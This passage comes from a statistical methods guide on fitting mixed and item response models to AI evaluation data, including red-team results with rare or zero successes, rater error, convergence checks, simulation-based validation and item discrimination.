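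1. Write the joint density as a chain, with the density of the first random effect, then the second given the first, and so on.
2. Approximate each link in the chain by a ratio of two Laplace approximations.
3. Integrate each link numerically along its one dimension, holding the earlier effects at their peak values, and rescale it so that its total probability is 1.
4. Multiply the rescaled links together and divide the integrand at the peak by the result.

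Without step 3, the errors would cancel and the result would be the ordinary Laplace approximation. The rescaling lets the method account for lopsided shapes and heavy tails. When the number of random effects is fixed, the relative error falls as n^(−3/2) instead of n^(−1).

On the salamander data, the improved approximation nearly reproduced the simulated maximum likelihood estimates. On 11 parallel threads, it took 9.5 minutes, or about three with a shortcut that approximates the peaks needed in step 2. Those data have 120 random effects, and a large response matrix has many more, so the method may be most useful as a check on the ordinary approximation. Ruli and colleagues note that the product of the rescaling constants is the ratio of the improved likelihood to the ordinary one. An evaluator can compute this ratio at the estimated variance and at a few values on either side. If it hardly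 changes, the ordinary likelihood is off by a nearly constant factor, which has little effect on the estimates, so they can be kept.

Importance sampling estimates the same ratio by simulation. The program draws many sets of random effects from the fitted normal curve, divides the true integrand by the height of that curve at each draw, and averages the results. The average converges to the exact correction as the number of draws grows. Ogden cautions that the variance of these ratios may be infinite, in which case the average converges slowly and erratically and the estimated simulation error is unreliable.

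Infinite variance is common for logistic mixed models. Far from the peak, the integrand falls only as fast as the normal distribution of the random effects, while the fitted curve falls faster because it also reflects the data. For a single random effect, the variance becomes infinite once n × p(1 − p) exceeds 1/σ². With σ² = 1 and pass rates near 50%, five responses are enough. Drawing from a distribution with heavier tails avoids this. Ruli and colleagues used Student's t with three degrees of freedom when they applied importance sampling to a regression problem. Even then, a few draws can dominate the average when there are hundreds of random effects.

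Other corrections suit particular data structures. Ogden's sequential reduction integrates out one random effect at a time and stores an approximation of the remaining function. This works well for pairwise contests in which each player meets only a few others, but in a complete response matrix the stored function soon depends on every ability. *Computation of Maximum Likelihood Estimates for Multiresponse Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2014) applies the fully exponential Laplace approximation, a more accurate variant, to effects that aren't nested.

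For most evaluations with crossed effects and few responses per item, a Hamiltonian sampler is easier to use than any of these. The Laplace fit can still provide useful starting values. Christoffersen and colleagues used theirs this way for the slower methods, and Lele and colleagues recommend the same despite their criticism.

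## Red-team data with few or no successes

Suppose 22 AI models each receive 200 harmful requests once, and every response has a 1% chance of being harmful. A success here is a harmful response. About 80% of the requests will produce no success from any AI model, and about three of the 22 AI models will finish with none at all. A mixed model of such data can go wrong in three ways that look alike:

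- **Approximation error.** The integrand is lopsided, so the normal curve in the Laplace approximation fits it badly. More accurate integration removes the error.
- **Lack of information.** The likelihood is nearly flat even when a program computes it exactly. Only more data or outside assumptions help.
- **Separation.** A group has only failures or only successes, so its fixed-effect estimate is infinite. A penalty or a prior distribution makes it finite.

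Each of them can cause extreme estimates, huge standard errors or convergence warnings, but the remedy for one does little to fix the others. The same problems arise on benchmarks that AI models almost always pass.

### How little a rare outcome reveals

The information about an item's difficulty from n responses is n × p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is the data part of the curvature H in the Laplace formula. For 22 responses, it is 5.5 units at a 50% success rate and 0.22 units at 1%, with corresponding standard errors of 0.43 and 2.1 logits. If difficulties have a variance of 1, their assumed normal distribution adds one unit. The data therefore provide 5.5 times as much information as the assumed distribution at a 50% success rate, but less than a quarter as much at 1%. An item with a 1% success rate needs about 556 responses to provide 5.5 units.

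Variance components are also hard to estimate, because most of the evidence that prompts differ comes from repeated successes on the same prompt. Suppose 50 prompts run ten times each produce five successes. If all prompts are equally vulnerable, the five successes fall on five different prompts 83% of the time, and the fit then estimates the variance between prompts as zero. A rough calculation suggests that the successes would still fall on five different prompts more than half the time if the prompts differed with a standard deviation of 1 logit.

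Benedetti, Platt and Atherton (2014), in *Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Binary Data*, simulated 424 combinations of sample size, group size and outcome rate, with 250 data sets for each. They used adaptive quadrature, so approximation error should have been small, and more quadrature points would not have made up for the lack of information in data with few successes. At an outcome rate of 5%, the fit failed to converge in 32% of runs on average, and the estimated variance was typically off by 56%, compared with 20% at an outcome rate of 50%.

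### Two studies that seem to disagree

Hamasha isolated the approximation error by fixing the parameters at known values. Across 21 rare-event cases, including the item with no successes in eight attempts, the log-likelihood from the Laplace approximation was off by 0.03 to 0.06. The approximate likelihood is too high for that item, but numerical integration shows that it is about 5% too low when there is one success in eight attempts.

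Hamasha also computed a score for how far each integrand departs from a normal curve, based on its skewness, its tails and its height at several points. The scores correlated strongly with the errors (rank correlation 0.84), and the three cases with no successes had by far the highest scores. Quadrature with 15 points cut the average error in the seven highest-scoring cases from 0.053 to 0.0001. Computing the scores and correcting those seven cases took slightly longer than applying quadrature to all 21, so an evaluator with one random effect per group may as well use quadrature throughout.

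Ju, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature*, found that quadrature with seven points did no better than Laplace on bias, convergence or the coverage of confidence intervals. They simulated meta-analyses of rare medical events, each combining four to ten clinical trials, with a 1% risk in the control groups. They ran 20,000 simulations for each combination of five true odds ratios and five amounts of variation between trials. When the treatment truly had no effect and trials varied little, three of the five equations they fitted gave an odds ratio of 250 or more in 10% to 15% of quadrature fits, compared with 0.3% of Laplace fits. Part of that gap may come from the optimisers, because they used two R packages, lme4 and GLMMadaptive.

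| | Hamasha | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group | 4 to 8 | Typically about 29 patients in a control group |
| Standard deviation of random effects | 3 logits | 0.2 to 1 logit |
| What they measured | Error in the log-likelihood at known parameters | Error in the estimated odds ratio |
| Crossed effects | None | None |

The difference in standard deviation explains much of the disagreement. For no successes in eight attempts, the error in the log-likelihood is 0.047 when the standard deviation is 3, 0.009 when it is 1, and about 0.00002 when it is 0.2. In many of Ju and colleagues' settings, the Laplace error was already close to zero, so quadrature could improve the result very little.

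Sampling noise would have hidden a moderate error in the Laplace approximation anyway. The meta-analyses that Ju and colleagues simulated had, on average, only about three events in all the control groups combined. With three events in each arm, a 95% interval for the odds ratio extends by a factor of about five in each direction, and with ten events by a factor of 2.4. Ju and colleagues advise having at least ten events in each arm. With fewer, most estimates were off by more than 50% whichever method they used. Their advice is therefore about how much information the data contain, and it doesn't show that Laplace is accurate for rare events in general.

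A red-team evaluation can resemble either study. If prompts differ greatly in vulnerability and each has only a few attempts, Hamasha's cases are more relevant. The toenail infection trial had similar data, and Laplace overestimated its variance by 30%. If prompts are alike or have many attempts each, quadrature will probably give nearly the same estimates as Laplace.

### Rare successes with crossed effects

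The closest tests on crossed data used much higher success rates. In *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models*, Bellio and colleagues simulated crossed data with an intercept of −1.2 on the probit scale, which gives average success rates of about 15% to 24% in the settings without predictors. In their hardest setting, a dataset of 100,000 responses had about four per row and 220 per column. Laplace estimated the column standard deviation about as precisely as theory predicts, but its estimate for the rows was clearly too low, and the bias shrank only slowly as the data grew. This fits the finding from crossed-effects theory that the number of responses per random effect matters more than the total.

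In *Fitting logistic multilevel models with crossed random effects*, Grilli and Innocenti (2016) simulated data with an average success rate of about two-thirds. With ten levels of each effect, one response per cell and true variances of 0.25, Laplace estimated a variance as exactly zero in more than a fifth of the data sets. Each level had ten responses, which carried roughly 2 units of information. At a 1% success rate, a level would need about 200 responses to carry as much, so many variance estimates from red-team data are likely to be zero.

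None of these studies combined crossed effects with success rates near 1%. Until one does, an evaluator with such data should treat a Laplace fit as provisional and check it with a sampler.

### What zero successes do to a fit

Suppose an AI model gives no harmful response in 500 attempts and has its own fixed effect. Leaving item effects aside, the log-likelihood is 500 × log(1 − p), which keeps rising as the logit falls:

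| Logit | Log-likelihood | Standard error | Estimate / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.02 | 6.6 | −1.5 |
| −15 | −0.0002 | 81 | −0.19 |
| −20 | −0.000001 | 985 | −0.02 |

The true maximum lies at minus infinity. The optimiser stops when further improvement falls below a set tolerance, so the printed estimate depends on its stopping rule. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026), an overview of separation, gives an example with a coefficient of 15.98, a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98.

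The usual Wald test can miss a real difference when one AI model has no successes. The test divides the estimate by its standard error, and under this kind of separation the standard error grows much faster than the estimate. Suppose one AI model has 0 successes in 500 attempts and another has 20 in 500. The Wald test finds no significant difference, but a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit with and without a difference, gives a statistic of 28, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. That calculation treats attempts as independent. If the same prompts are run repeatedly, the evaluator should instead compare mixed models fitted with and without the difference.

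If abilities are random effects, the estimate stays finite because the normal distribution pulls it towards the abilities of the other AI models. Suppose the others succeed 2% of the time, abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit, and there are again no item effects. The AI model with no successes then gets an estimated success rate of 0.35%. With a standard deviation of 2 logits, the estimate would be 0.14%. If the others succeeded 20% of the time and the standard deviation were still 1, it would be 0.71%. The same 500 failures can give estimates that differ fivefold because the estimate depends mostly on the comparison group.

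Treating items as fixed effects causes separation on a larger scale. Every request that never succeeded gets an infinite difficulty estimate and drops out of the comparison. In the opening example, only the 20% of requests with a success would help to compare the AI models. If no AI model has any success, the intercept estimate goes to minus infinity, and the data contain no information about the variance components.

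### Penalties and priors

Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2023), in *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, add a small penalty to the log-likelihood ℓ. With one set of random effects, the program maximizes

ℓ + c × [½ log det(XᵀWX) + D(log σ)], with c = 2√(k/n)

Here k is the number of fixed effects, n is the number of responses, and X is the matrix of predictors for the fixed effects. W holds p(1 − p) for each response, with the random effects set to zero. If any fixed effect goes to infinity, the determinant goes to zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the maximum must occur at a finite value.

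D keeps the standard deviation σ away from zero and infinity. It equals −x²/2 when x is between −1 and 1, and ½ − |x| otherwise. It is highest at σ = 1, so if the data contain no information about a variance, the penalty alone will put the estimated standard deviation close to 1 logit. Sterzinger and Kosmidis call the penalty soft because the factor c shrinks as the data grow. They prove that, under standard conditions, the estimates have the same large-sample properties as maximum likelihood estimates.

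Their first example has 80 observations of whether sea stars attacked coral under four treatments, in ten blocks. After they removed one unusual observation, the maximum likelihood estimates were infinite. Two optimisers stopped at intercepts of 15.9 and 15.4, even though the program used 100 quadrature points, so accurate integration doesn't fix separation. The soft penalty gave an intercept of 8.1, with a standard error of 3.2.

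A finite estimate can still have an interval too wide to be useful. With 22 AI models and 500 attempts each, c is 0.089. If item effects are again left out, an AI model with no successes has an estimated rate of about 0.009% and a standard error of 4.7 logits. The usual 95% interval would extend to 49%, although 500 independent failures rule out a rate anywhere near that high. The penalty helps the rest of the fit converge, but the evaluator needs another method to calculate the upper limit.

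Sterzinger and Kosmidis work with independent groups. Their argument for finite estimates only requires that the likelihood cannot exceed 1, so it should also hold for crossed effects if the likelihood is exact. Their proof of good large-sample behaviour doesn't automatically extend to crossed effects.

Prior distributions also keep estimates finite, but the choice of prior matters. Sterzinger and Kosmidis tested the default normal priors in the R package blme, which are centred on zero for each coefficient. Changing the reference treatment should only have reversed the sign of the difference between two treatments, but the estimate changed from −4.73 to 5.75. Priors on differences from a baseline AI model would have the same problem, which can be avoided by giving each AI model its own logit with the same prior. The default variance prior in blme prevents estimates of zero but not infinite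 ones, and in a second data set it gave variance estimates above 800. A prior for a standard deviation should therefore make very large values unlikely as well.

Kimball, Shantz and colleagues (2018), in *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data*, show that priors can work with crossed effects. On a data set of 15,360 responses from 20 German speakers to 24 pictures, lme4 didn't converge for the model they wanted to fit, but a Bayesian fit with weak priors did. They warn against the common habit of dropping random effects until the warnings stop, because a convergence failure isn't evidence that the dropped effects are absent.

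Their priors make logits beyond −5 or 5 unlikely, which suits language experiments better than red-teaming. A logit of −5 is a success rate of 0.67%, and many harmful requests succeed less often than that. For an AI model with no successes in 500 attempts, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 gives a most probable logit that corresponds to a success rate of 0.20% if the prior is centred at 0, and 0.07% if it is centred at −5. An evaluator should choose the centre from earlier evaluations of similar systems, and refit with a second prior to show how much the result depends on the choice of prior.

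### An upper limit when nothing succeeded

With no successes in n independent attempts, the exact upper 95% limit is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% probability:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 500 the limit is 0.6%. A quick approximation is 3/n.

Repeated runs of the same prompt aren't independent. Suppose the 500 attempts are ten runs of each of 50 prompts, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.5. At low rates, this means that a prompt that has succeeded once has about a 50% chance of succeeding on the next run. The correction used earlier for several raters divides the number of attempts by the design effect:

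effective attempts = 500 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 91

The upper limit rises to about 3%, five times the original figure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the design effect corrects a variance and is only a rough guide to the probability of a clean result. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt's success rate comes from a beta distribution. When nothing succeeds and rates are low, R runs of a prompt with correlation ρ then count as about

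1 + 1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + 2r) + … + 1/(1 + (R − 1)r) attempts, with r = ρ/(1 − ρ)

For ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the sum is 2.93 per prompt, or 146 for all 50, and the upper limit is 2.0%. The limit also depends on the assumed distribution of success rates across prompts. If some prompts succeed about half the time and the rest never do, the limit is 3.0% at the same correlation.

A result with no successes contains no evidence about the correlation or the shape, since both concern how successes cluster. The evaluator has to take them from an earlier version of the AI model or from other AI models that had successes. A mixed model can do this by estimating the variance between prompts from all the AI models together, assuming that prompts vary as much for the AI model with no successes. Without such data, the safe choice is to count prompts rather than attempts. No successes on 50 independent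 prompts gives an upper limit of 5.8% for the share of prompts that succeed at least once in ten runs. The rate per attempt cannot be higher than that share.

The numerator and denominator also need to count the same thing. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four problem cases among 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, so users' risk per response depends on how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which the card doesn't report.

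### When the rater is wrong

At low success rates, even a good rater's false alarms can outnumber the real successes. Suppose 1% of responses are truly harmful, and an AI rater flags 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and 3% of the harmless ones. The observed rate is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 3.9%

Only 0.9 percentage points of that come from harmful responses, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged cases are real.

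If both error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This correction recovers the true rate of 1% in the example, but it is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. The corrected rate is 2.1% if the evaluator believes the false-alarm rate is 2%, and slightly below zero if they believe it is 4%. Measuring a 3% false-alarm rate on 200 harmless responses leaves a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the true rate of 1%.

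Another correction multiplies the observed rate by the rater's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used it on attacks scored by AI judges, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. This method corrects for false alarms but not for missed cases. Precision also changes with the true rate. The rater in the example has a precision of 23% when 1% of responses are harmful and 88% when 20% are, so an evaluator can't apply the precision measured on an attack that often succeeds to one that rarely does. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) advises evaluators to report a judge's precision and sensitivity on a human-labelled part of the same data.

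False alarms accumulate when an evaluation counts a prompt as broken if any of its responses is flagged. With a 3% false-alarm rate and 50 attempts, a prompt that never produces a harmful response still has a 78% chance of at least one flag.

The severity term in a mixed model doesn't solve this. False alarms put a floor under the observed rate, while a severity term only shifts the logit. If two AI models have true rates of 0.1% and 1%, the rater flags 3.1% and 3.9% of their responses. The true odds differ by a factor of ten and the observed odds by a factor of 1.26. A Bayesian program can include the floor by setting the probability of a flag to

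false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × p

where p is the success probability from the mixed model. lme4 can fit the same equation if both error rates are known, but the evaluator has to supply a custom link function.

When successes are rare, having people read every flagged response is usually simpler. In the example, 500 attempts produce about 19 flags, of which four or five are real. Missed cases are harder to find because the 481 unflagged responses contain about 0.5 harmful responses on average. The evaluator should measure sensitivity on a separate set of responses known to be harmful, then divide the upper limit on the success rate by that sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 50%, no flags in 500 independent attempts gives a limit of 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

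### What a clean result can prove

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate and an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio is

[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If they are independent, seeing no successful attacks is about 14 times more likely when the true attack success rate is 0.5% than when it is 1%, but only 1.3 times more likely when the rate is 0.05% than when it is 0.1%. An AI model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

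Kaur calculates how many independent prompts different claims require:

| Claim from a clean result | Elevated rate 1% | Elevated rate 0.1% | Elevated rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model with the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

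The factor of 100 would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Seven of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined have at least the 299 prompts that the weakest claim requires for a rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100, too few for any of these claims at 0.1%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of an elevated rate if that rate is below about 0.0014%.

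Comparing two AI models takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's attack success rate. Detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. An evaluation with no successful attacks can therefore set a useful upper limit even if it is too small to show that a new model is safer than the old one.

Kaur also argues that above a rate of about 0.13%, a clean AdvBench result is stronger evidence than a single observed harm. The arithmetic is right, but at a rate of 1% both results favour the safer hypothesis. An AI model with that rate should produce about five harms in 520 prompts, so observing only one suggests a lower rate. Still, no number of clean prompts can cancel out a confirmed failure, because one reproducible harmful response proves that the AI model can produce it.

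A small number of trials can also provide strong evidence. Kaur considers a hypothetical expert campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts would at a rate of 0.1%. The evaluator must count the whole campaign as one trial because the expert chooses each attempt in light of the previous ones. The evaluator must also get the 90% figure by testing the procedure on a system known to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that laboratories almost never publish such a rate.

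All these limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the finding doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate misuse. Applying a result with few or no successes to deliberate misuse still requires some argument that the test prompts represent it.

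### Choosing an analysis

The number of confirmed successes is a better guide to choosing an analysis than the number of attempts. The thresholds below are rules of thumb based on the groups Ju and colleagues used for events per arm. Successes should count in full only if they come from different prompts, since five successes on one prompt may reflect a single weakness.

| Confirmed successes for an AI model | Main problem | Suggested analysis |
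|---|---|---|
| 0 | Separation | Report an exact upper limit, adjusted for repeated runs and missed cases. For comparisons, use a likelihood-ratio test or a Bayesian mixed model, and ignore Wald tests. |
| 1 to 4 | Lack of information | Report the count and an exact or beta-binomial interval. Use a mixed model only with priors, and show the result under a second prior. |
| 5 to 9 | Lack of information, often with separation among prompts | Fit a Bayesian mixed model with random prompts. Expect to detect only large differences between AI models. |
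| 10 or more, with few attempts per prompt | Approximation error | Treat AI models as fixed and prompts as random, and use at least 15 quadrature points. With further random effects, use a sampler. |
| 10 or more, with several successes on most prompts | Usually none of the three | Use the Laplace approximation and check it once with quadrature or a sampler. |

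## Checking a fit and reporting it

A bad data file can distort a mixed model far more than the Laplace approximation does, so checking should start before the fit. Bulut downloaded 168 runs of SWE-bench Verified and recomputed each run's pass rate from its task-by-task results. Forty-one runs also had a pass rate in their metadata, and for 39 of them the two rates agreed to within one percentage point. The other two files were corrupt. One listed every task as failed for a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported rate of 69.6%. The other listed about 90% of tasks as failed for a Claude 3.7 Sonnet run with a reported rate of 52.8%.

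With both files left in, the variance of the pair effect was 1.67 instead of 0.29. Readers could easily have taken the higher figure as evidence that particular AI models suit particular scaffolds, and a convergence check would not have caught the mistake. The other 127 runs had no rate to compare. If corrupt files are as common among them, about six remain in the data. An evaluator can look for them by sorting the estimated pair effects and opening the files behind the most extreme ones.

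Answer keys can be wrong too. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong keys in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 AI models. They fitted two curves to each item, one in which the chance of matching the key rises to 100% for the strongest AI models and one in which it falls to zero. An item is suspect if the falling curve fits better. GPT-5.4, given the opinions of several strong AI models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspect items had wrong keys. Listing the items on which the ten best AI models most often contradicted the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%, without any curve fitting.

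The response matrix should also vary enough to fit a model. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) computes 4p(1 − p) from each pass rate p and requires an average of at least 0.3, both over AI models and over items. The measure is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.3 at 8% or 92%, and 0.04 at 1%, so most red-team data would fail this test.

### Whether the optimiser finished

lme4's `allFit()` function refits the same equation with every available optimiser. The results read like a comparison between lme4 and glmmTMB: if the log-likelihoods differ, at least one optimiser stopped early, and the evaluator should restart from the best result and see whether it improves. If the log-likelihoods match but the estimates differ, the likelihood is flat, so the data don't determine those estimates. A disconnected design or separation is a likely cause.

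Comparing nested models is another check. Adding a term can't lower the maximised log-likelihood, because the larger model can set that term to zero. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) saw the likelihood fall on several benchmarks when they gave each item a fourth parameter, and concluded that the optimisation had failed.

Evaluators differ in how they treat convergence warnings. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) counts every warning as an error, tries other optimisers and, if they fail too, removes a random effect. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) keeps fits that lme4 marked as not converged, because the remaining gradients were small (0.001 to 0.013), and lists the warnings in its table of fits. Agreement with a second optimiser would be stronger evidence of convergence than a small gradient.

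*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-analyses a test of mathematical reasoning, switched to bootstrapping after several fits failed to converge. It discards resampled fits that give warnings and reports the share that succeeded. Readers need that share because resamples with extreme results tend to fail most often, so discarding many of them could make the bootstrap intervals too narrow.

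### Variances at zero

The function `isSingular()` checks whether lme4 has estimated a variance as zero or nearly zero. A zero estimate is weak evidence that the effect is absent, because in Grilli and Innocenti's simulations, small data sets often gave a zero estimate when the true variance was positive.

Removing a term with an estimated variance of exactly zero leaves the other estimates unchanged, because its effects were all zero. The evaluator should still report the removal. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) is a good example, since it names the random effect it dropped from its count models because the variance was near zero. One reduced model still produced a warning, but refitting it with another optimiser and another distribution gave nearly the same fixed effects.

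To check whether a variance estimated as zero could still be large enough to matter, the evaluator can simulate data with the smallest such variance, refit the model, and count how often the estimate is zero. If it is zero in 40% of the simulations, the original estimate is weak evidence that the variance is negligible.

### Refitting by a second method

The second fit should use a different approximation, such as quadrature or a sampler. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) started with a Bayesian fit and checked it with restricted maximum likelihood. The variance components had the same ranking and similar values in both fits, so the priors had not produced the result.

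The comparison should include the variances as well as the abilities. Bulut's ability estimates correlated .999 with those from mirt, a separate program for item response models. But when the response matrix is complete, both sets of estimates closely follow the raw totals, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the variances are right.

### Simulating from the fitted model

Simulation tests the whole procedure on data for which the evaluator knows the right answer:

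1. Treat the estimated fixed effects and variances as the truth.
2. Draw new random effects from normal distributions with those variances.
3. Compute the success probability of every response and draw a pass or fail. Leave the same cells empty as in the real matrix.
4. Refit the equation with the same software and settings.
5. Repeat this several hundred times and compare the estimates with the values from step 1.

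In lme4 this takes two lines:

```
sims   <- simulate(fit, nsim = 200, seed = 1)
refits <- lapply(sims, function(y) refit(fit, y))
```

Steps 2 and 3 don't involve the difficult integral, so the simulated data contain no approximation error. Any consistent gap between the refitted values and the values used to simulate the data comes from the fitting method or the small data set. For example, if the original fit gives an item variance of 0.87 and the refits average 0.77, the procedure underestimates the variance by about 0.10. Adding this to the original estimate gives a rough corrected value of 0.97.

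The refits also show how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true value. With 200 repeats, an interval with true 95% coverage will usually contain it in 92% to 98% of them, so 85% is clearly too low. The simulation can't show whether the equation suits the real data, because the simulated data follow it exactly.

Bulut ran such a study with 160 artificial leaderboards. Each had 15 AI models and 6 scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 1 logit between AI models and 1.5 between tasks. Bulut varied the number of tasks (200 or 500), the share of the 90 possible pairings of AI model and scaffold that had run (30% or 60%), and the spread of the scaffold and pair effects. All 160 fits converged, taking seven seconds on average. The table shows the averages, with true variances in brackets. Its last two columns cover pairings that had not run.

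| Scaffold SD | Pair SD | Estimated scaffold variance | Estimated pair variance | Error in predicted pass rate | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 (0.09) | 0.09 (0.09) | 5.2 points | 88% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 (0.64) | 0.10 (0.09) | 5.4 points | 82% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.14 (0.09) | 0.92 (1.00) | 13.8 points | 92% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.75 (0.64) | 0.83 (1.00) | 14.8 points | 90% |

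The variance estimates are fairly close to the true values, but the intervals are too narrow in every row. Bulut attributes this to standard errors that understate the uncertainty in the AI model and scaffold effects when there are only six scaffolds. That would explain why coverage is worst in the second row, where scaffolds differ a lot and the pair effect adds little width to the interval. If the errors are roughly normal, the intervals in the second row would have to be about 46% wider to reach 95% coverage, compared with 12% in the third row.

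Even the sparser artificial leaderboards contained 30% of the possible pairings, but the real SWE-bench data contain about 2%. The study therefore supports variance shares estimated from well-crossed data, such as Bulut's connected core, but not the split between AI models and scaffolds in the full data. Simulating from the full fit with the real pattern of pairings would have tested that split directly.

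### Bootstrap intervals and tests

The same loop gives parametric bootstrap intervals, like those for Bulut's variance shares. The evaluator takes the middle 95% of the refitted values as the interval. In lme4, `confint(fit, method = "boot", nsim = 1000)` computes these intervals for the fixed effects and standard deviations.

These intervals inherit any bias in the fit. In the example above, the interval would centre on 0.77, further from the truth than the original estimate of 0.87. The intervals are also too narrow when a variance is estimated as zero, because the simulated data then contain no variation from that random effect.

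A likelihood-ratio test of whether a variance is zero is conservative as software usually runs it. The software compares the test statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which assumes that the estimate can fall on either side of the true value. A variance can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, about half of large data sets give an estimate of exactly zero and a test statistic of zero. The usual 5% threshold of 3.84 therefore produces false positives only about 2.5% of the time. The threshold that gives 5% is 2.71, and the usual p-value is twice as large as it should be.

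Bulut's test of the scaffold effect in the connected core gave a statistic of 2.6 and a p-value of .11. The correction halves the p-value to about .05, so the evidence for differences between scaffolds is borderline. The pair effect has a statistic of 185, so the correction makes no difference there.

The proportion of zeros can differ from one half when an effect has few levels, as with 10 scaffolds. A bootstrap test does not rely on this proportion. The evaluator simulates data from the model fitted without the random effect, fits the equations with and without the effect to each simulated data set, and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Both fits use the Laplace approximation, so the reference distribution also accounts for the approximation's error, which can change a log-likelihood by several points. Each simulation requires two fits. One fit to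 Bulut's full data takes a few minutes, so a thousand simulations would take several days on one processor.

### Few AI models and odd distributions

Evaluators have far fewer AI models to test than schools have students, and the models' abilities may form clusters. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects estimates, using 18,000 simulation conditions based on six benchmarks. They generated data from three item response models and compared four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when abilities weren't normally distributed.

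The study did not test mixed models fitted by the Laplace approximation, so it doesn't show how well they would have done. Still, a mixed model with random abilities also assumes normality, and a handful of responses gives any method little information about an item. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations in which adding items improved the ability estimates but hardly improved the item estimates, which needed more AI models.

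Treating AI models as fixed effects removes the assumption about how abilities are distributed. If the AI models are random effects, a histogram of the estimated abilities is a useful check as long as each estimate is based on hundreds of results with a mix of passes and failures. With little data, shrinkage can hide clusters. The evaluator can also repeat the simulation with abilities drawn from two clusters, refit the usual equation, and see whether the conclusions change.

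### Whether items discriminate equally

The Rasch form assumes that every item separates strong from weak AI models equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks with 192 AI models. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight, and the estimated discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. AIC was also lower with unequal discriminations on all eight, but BIC was lower for the Rasch form on seven. The two-parameter form adds one parameter per item, and with about 170 AI models the BIC penalty for each is about 5.1 points, compared with 2 for AIC.

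Discriminations may well differ between items, but they can still be hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the AI models into random halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items, and estimated those items' discriminations again with the other half. On AdvBench, the items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Using prior distributions raised that to 68%. An evaluator who weights items by discrimination therefore needs priors, even with nearly 200 AI models.

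The weights may not carry over to another version of the test either. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models to the results of about 100 AI models on translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* On a mathematics test in 11 languages, agreement between the languages' item rankings was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1.

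Unequal discriminations often change rankings very little. The abilities Bulut estimated from the two forms correlated .995 on SWE-bench Verified, even though the median discrimination was 2.3. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), rank correlations between two-parameter abilities and raw scores were between .97 and 1.00 on each safety benchmark.

Even with a correlation of .995, the two forms can rank close competitors differently. The abilities of Bulut's runs have a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits, so the two forms typically differ by about 0.18 logits after rescaling, slightly more than the median standard error of 0.14. The Rasch form is good enough for a broad ranking, but an evaluator who wants to say which of two closely ranked runs is better should check that both forms put them in the same order.

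### Whether one ability is enough

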